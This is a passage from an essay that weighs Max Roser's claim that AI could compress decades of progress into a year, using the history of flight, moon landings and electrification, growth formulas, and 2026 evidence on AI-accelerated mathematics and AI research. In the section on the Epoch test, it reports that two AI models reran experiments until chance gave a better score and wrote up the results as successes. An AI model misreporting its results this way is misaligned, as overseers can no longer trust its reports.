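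Steady progress can still look sudden to the people it affects. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) explains how this happened with the speed of Atlantic crossings. The Wrights' airplane was already about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Airplanes kept getting faster as their range grew, but their speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until one crossed the ocean nonstop in 1919, about four times as fast as the record liner.

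The two AI trends in the sample, chess programs and image recognition, had no jump equal to more than ten years of progress. But two trends are very few, and the image data covered only 2010 to 2012.

### Flight after 1969

The last moon landing was Apollo 17, in December 1972. Spending on Apollo had peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and NASA asked for no Apollo money for 1974. Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at roughly the speed of today's jets. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has done so since.

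In April 2026, the four astronauts of Artemis II flew around the moon and traveled farther from Earth than anyone before them. They did not land or enter lunar orbit, according to OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026). NASA plans to test docking with new landers in Earth orbit on Artemis III in 2027 and to land astronauts on the moon on Artemis IV in 2028. NASA has already delayed the landing from 2026, according to Live Science's *NASA announces sweeping overhaul of Artemis return to moon*. If the new date holds, 56 years will have passed between moon landings, ten fewer than between the Wrights' first flight and Armstrong's landing.

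A skeptic can therefore tell the same story as one about a plateau. Someone born in 1973 is now over 50, and no one has walked on the moon in their lifetime. Anyone who in 1969 expected progress to continue at the same pace would have been badly wrong. Wernher von Braun, the designer of the Saturn V, made this mistake that August when he presented a plan to put people on Mars in 1982.

The usual reply is that a plateau does not undo the change that came before it. Jet travel, satellites and nuclear missiles all stayed, and the world of 1969 would have been just as strange to someone from 1903 if progress had stopped on the night of the moon landing. This is a good reply, and it would also apply to AI, which could level off after it had already changed the world. But it works better for jets and missiles than for the moon landing. Roser's example starts with the airplane, which remade the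 world, but ends with a feat that changed few people's daily lives.

The plateau also has causes that might not apply to other technologies. Dreier (2026) estimates in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and that Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by the same point. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, puts more weight on management, blaming institutional inertia, misplaced priorities and decades of decisions, some of them imposed on the agency (Cowing, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, 2026). Isaacman is defending his own reforms, so he has a reason to stress management. On either account, the obstacle was funding or management rather than physics, and a technology with eager private buyers might not stall in the same way.

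Long pauses followed earlier technological leaps too. Egyptian builders raised the height of the tallest structure from 13 meters to 146.5 meters within about a century. Grace points out that nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, lost money for years, and apparently kept its size record for four decades.

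### Was the moon landing unimaginable?

People imagined going to the moon long before anyone did, so Roser's word for such technologies, "unimaginable," fits the moon landing badly. Lucian of Samosata wrote about a voyage to the moon in the second century. In Jules Verne's 1865 novel, three men set off for the moon from Florida, and Georges Méliès made a film about a moon voyage in 1902, a year before the Wrights flew. But people lacked a reliable sense of whether and when a moon landing would happen.

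Some forecasts were far too pessimistic. In October 1903, the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop, and the Wrights flew 69 days later. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother people would not fly for fifty years. In 1957, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest said that a crewed trip to the moon would never happen, regardless of future scientific advances.

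Others were far too optimistic. Besides von Braun's plan for Mars, there was Pan Am's waiting list for passenger flights to the moon, which more than 90,000 people had joined by the time the airline closed it in 1971.

These examples are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that people expect the recent pace of change to continue, so they underestimate a technology before it takes off and overestimate it at its peak. Roser's essay warns only about underestimating change, which was the right advice in 1903 but the wrong advice in 1969, when people expected too much.

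### From first flight to common use

Roser's claim about lifetimes concerns technologies that became *common*, but his timeline mostly marks when technologies first appeared. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first working version to common use, often takes decades. Only 28 people have flown to the moon, 24 under Apollo and four on Artemis II. Even ordinary flight is less common than it seems from a rich country. Stefan Gössling and Andreas Humpe estimate that only about 11% of the world's population took a flight in 2018.

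The data are better for electric light, another of Roser's examples. Thomas Edison demonstrated his lamp in 1879. US Census Bureau figures show that 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907, 35% in 1920, 68% in 1930 and 94% in 1950. Farms were the last to get it, and only about one in ten had it in 1930. Someone born on an American farm in 1879 might not have had electric light until old age, even though a child born in a city that year might have grown up with it.

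These figures partly support Roser, because the 71 years from the first lamp to nearly every home fit within a long life. But they also show that a technology can take half a century after its date on a timeline to reach most people. Older methods can also survive for a long time. Grace found that cotton producers kept using other ways of removing seeds for at least sixty years after Eli Whitney's gin of 1793.

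Technology can also spread much faster. In Pew Research Center surveys, 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 81% did in 2019. Phone makers could rely on existing mobile networks and electric sockets, whereas the electric companies had to run a wire to every house.

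## Could AI compress decades of change into a year?

Roser bases his claim about AI more on a mechanism than on the record of past technologies. He calls intelligence "the main driver of innovation itself" and expects AI to increase its supply. Innovation would then speed up, and change that now takes decades might happen in a year or less. Evidence from 2026 supports the idea that AI can speed up research, at least in a few fields. Compressing decades into a single year is much harder to defend, because it needs a roughly thirtyfold speed-up in almost everything innovation depends on, much of which isn't thinking. Innovation also needs customers, for example, and Concorde had too few despite its designers' intelligence.

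### A process for automating science

In the endnote that the reprints dropped, Roser names his source, Karnofsky's concept of a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement," or PASTA. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky uses the term for AI, whether one system or many, that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

PASTA would restore the feedback loop between people and ideas, which weakened when rising wealth stopped leading people to have more children. As people got richer, they could buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting twenty years for new human researchers to grow up.

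An endnote to Roser's article gives two early steps in this direction, both from DeepMind. AlphaFold helped with a major problem in biology, and another system found new algorithms useful for building AI. Each was a specialized tool for one part of a research project, while people chose the problem and decided what to do with the answer.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the definition. If AI can do *everything* that scientific progress requires of people, a large acceleration seems close to certain. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky names full automation as the weakest point of his argument and asks what would happen if AI could do only 99% of the work.

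### How much research would it take?

Economists who study growth often write the production of ideas like this:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which research adds to it.
- S is research effort, such as the number of scientists.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) is the payoff from extra effort. At 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Below 1, some of them duplicate one another's work.
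- φ (phi) is the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. If it is positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find. If it is negative, the easy ones have already gone.

Fitting 30 years of change into one year requires a 30-fold rise in dA/dt. If A is held fixed, S has to rise by a factor of 30^(1/λ), which is 30 if λ is 1 and 900 if λ is 0.5. UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers in the world in 2018, so the first case would take the equivalent of 270 million researchers and the second about 8 billion, nearly one for every person alive.

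Holding A fixed probably makes the task look too easy. Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity is falling, and their estimates imply a φ of about −2.1 for the US economy if λ is 1. If technology normally improves by 2% a year, thirty years of progress raises A by 81%. By the end of the compressed year, each further percent of growth would take about 6.3 times as much effort as at the start (1.81 to the power 3.1), so keeping up the pace would take about 190 times today's research effort (30 × 6.3).

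These numbers would be absurd for human scientists, but they are less so for software that companies can copy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, examines the possibility that AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months. Only thousands of people now work on research and development (R&D) for the most advanced AI, and GovAI estimates that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. That roughly thousandfold increase would be enough for the 900-fold case, but it applies to one small field and counts only researchers. If S also includes laboratories, test equipment and computing power for experiments, copying the researchers raises only part of S.

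### The work that can't be hurried

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter:

time needed = 30 years × [f + (1 − f)/s]

Here f is the share of the work that nobody can speed up, and s is how many times faster the rest gets done. If f is 10%, thirty years of progress take at least three years, even if AI does everything else instantly. If f is above about 3.3%, they take more than a year however fast AI works. In Karnofsky's case of 99% automation, they could fit into one year if AI did its share about 42 times faster than people do now.

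The formula is too strict because it treats the work as a fixed series of steps. Researchers can replace a slow experiment with a simulation, or run a thousand experiments at once. Still, a fixed share of a few percent is a reasonable assumption for a process that includes building factories and testing drugs on people.

### Compression or slow diffusion?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one of the fullest arguments for compression, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), writing for the research group Forethought, argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Their main reason is that the total research effort AI could supply is, by their estimate, growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by around 4%. Once AI matches people at research, such rapid growth could more than offset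 even steeply diminishing returns.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products, which is limited by how fast people and institutions change. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reason to be slow to hand over decisions, since mistakes can do serious harm and someone has to answer for them. The share of people who have tried a technology can also overstate how much they use it. In an August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did.

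Both sides agree that institutions are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor think this slows change, while MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology will advance too quickly for institutions to keep up, leaving governments too little time to make hard decisions.

The best reply to the slow-diffusion argument is that an AI company can use a better model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or other institutions to adopt it. The GovAI paper makes this point about software, since a developer can use an improved system for further work almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore a weak reason to expect slow progress in AI itself, though it is a strong reason to expect a delay before daily life changes.

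Each side has since made some concessions. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over its own development within a few years. Both groups agreed that if companies soon built and deployed a very strong form of human-level AI, it would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that companies will do this soon, so much of the disagreement is now about timing.

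In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought guessed that if AI fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Davidson and Houlden take the idea very seriously, but their estimates still fall well short of thirty years in one. Their estimates also concern progress in AI, whereas Roser is writing about change in the world at large.

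### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, decades of results have arrived in months. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the rate is at least 70 times the average for those years. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it in November with unreleased versions of Claude, the company's AI model.

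A month earlier, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it gave to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs that a computer can check came with 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs. The paper's very rough estimate is that a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

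This shows that AI can speed up discovery 30-fold in at least one field. It is a much closer precedent than the moon landing, because AI produced the speedup.

But mathematics is about the easiest field to speed up. A proof needs no laboratory, and software can check it within hours. The problems were also already listed in precise language, so the model didn't have to identify worthwhile questions. In the formula, f was close to zero. The top 100 is also a narrow measure, because companies had an incentive to target famous problems, and solving them is only part of what mathematicians do.

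The results have also changed little outside mathematics so far. In October, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of the OpenAI results. He has no doubt that some will follow once people understand the new ideas, and he thinks critics who dwell on the lack of uses misunderstand how mathematics eventually helps the rest of science. He is probably right, but Roser's claim depends on how soon that help arrives.

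### AI research on AI

The most direct test of the feedback loop is whether AI is speeding up AI research, and the best evidence available is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

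The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Even at twice the usual pace, thirty years of progress would take fifteen years, and fitting them into one year would require a thirtyfold speedup.

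The trend matters more than the current level, and it makes a stronger case for compression. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August that AI was completing 26% of the company's internal R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest went at its old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. METR's larger figure, if right, suggests that AI also speeds up much of the work that people still supervise closely.

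*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which models had to carry out a whole research project alone. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized AI chips to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It cut them off from the internet and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen this method.

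Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for the extra time Sol's method took. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results as if they had succeeded. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

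The test used a single human invention, so the percentages could differ greatly for another one. The result also fits METR's finding better than it first appears to, because AI can double the pace of a team whose members pick the questions and catch the errors, and still fail when nobody does either. AISI's *Technical primer*, a November 2026 introduction from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the same division of labor, with AI agents writing code and running experiments while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Human judgment is then the bottleneck, and dishonest write-ups make that bottleneck worse because someone has to check every result.

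### Experiments, patients and productivity

Outside software, the slow steps are easier to see. In January 2020, scientists at Moderna designed their Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published. US regulators authorized it eleven months later. Most of that time went on manufacturing and trials, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. In the trials, volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers then waited for enough of them to catch the disease.

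The example somewhat understates how much AI might speed things up, because the design was quick only after decades of earlier work on messenger RNA and coronaviruses, and AI might have shortened that work. But the trial had almost unlimited money and governments eager to approve the vaccine, and most drugs take far longer to test.

Even ordinary office work has been harder to automate than test scores suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on the organization's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards they apply to staff. The two best models averaged 65%. This is fast progress, since AI had failed every task in an earlier trial by one researcher. But Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its scores.

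If decades of change arrived in one year, productivity figures should eventually show it. Total factor productivity growing at 1% a year rises by about 35% in thirty years, and no rich country's statistics show anything like that in a single year. In 2024, Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That now looks too low, because he relied on studies of older AI tools and set aside large scientific breakthroughs, which he thought unlikely to matter within the decade. But even a 35% rise spread over ten years would be about fifty times his forecast.

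### What the experts expect

Roser supports his claim with the views of AI experts, which he collected in Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023). Its main source is a 2022 survey in which 356 of the 4,271 researchers contacted gave complete answers on human-level AI. Half of the 356 thought there was at least an even chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist before 2061. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a date of 2040, using a less demanding definition of human-level AI.

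Roser warns that experts in a technology are not necessarily good at predicting it, and that small changes in a question's wording produce very different answers. In an earlier edition of the survey, researchers expected machines that could do every *task* by 2061 but every *occupation* only by 2138, although the two questions are logically similar. He concludes from the surveys only that most experts consider very powerful AI a serious prospect, which is a fair reading.

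A larger survey gave an earlier date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and put the 50% chance at 2047. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered before nearly all of AI's recent contributions to research.

The same survey also asked what would happen after human-level AI, which addresses Roser's claim more directly than his own article did. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty. Respondents also rated the argument that if AI did nearly all research, progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, though at ten times the speed, thirty years of progress would still take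 three years. These researchers took extreme acceleration seriously but mostly didn't expect it to follow human-level AI immediately.

Newer forecasts give shorter timelines, but they come from individuals who follow AI closely, not from broad surveys. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several reactions to METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

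Forecasters have mostly had to move their dates earlier, which is a reason to take Todd's date seriously. But he is extending a curve that has only just begun to rise steeply, and the last few percent of the work may be the hardest to automate. If he is right, AI companies will have automated their own research by 2028, but running drug trials and building power stations will still take years.
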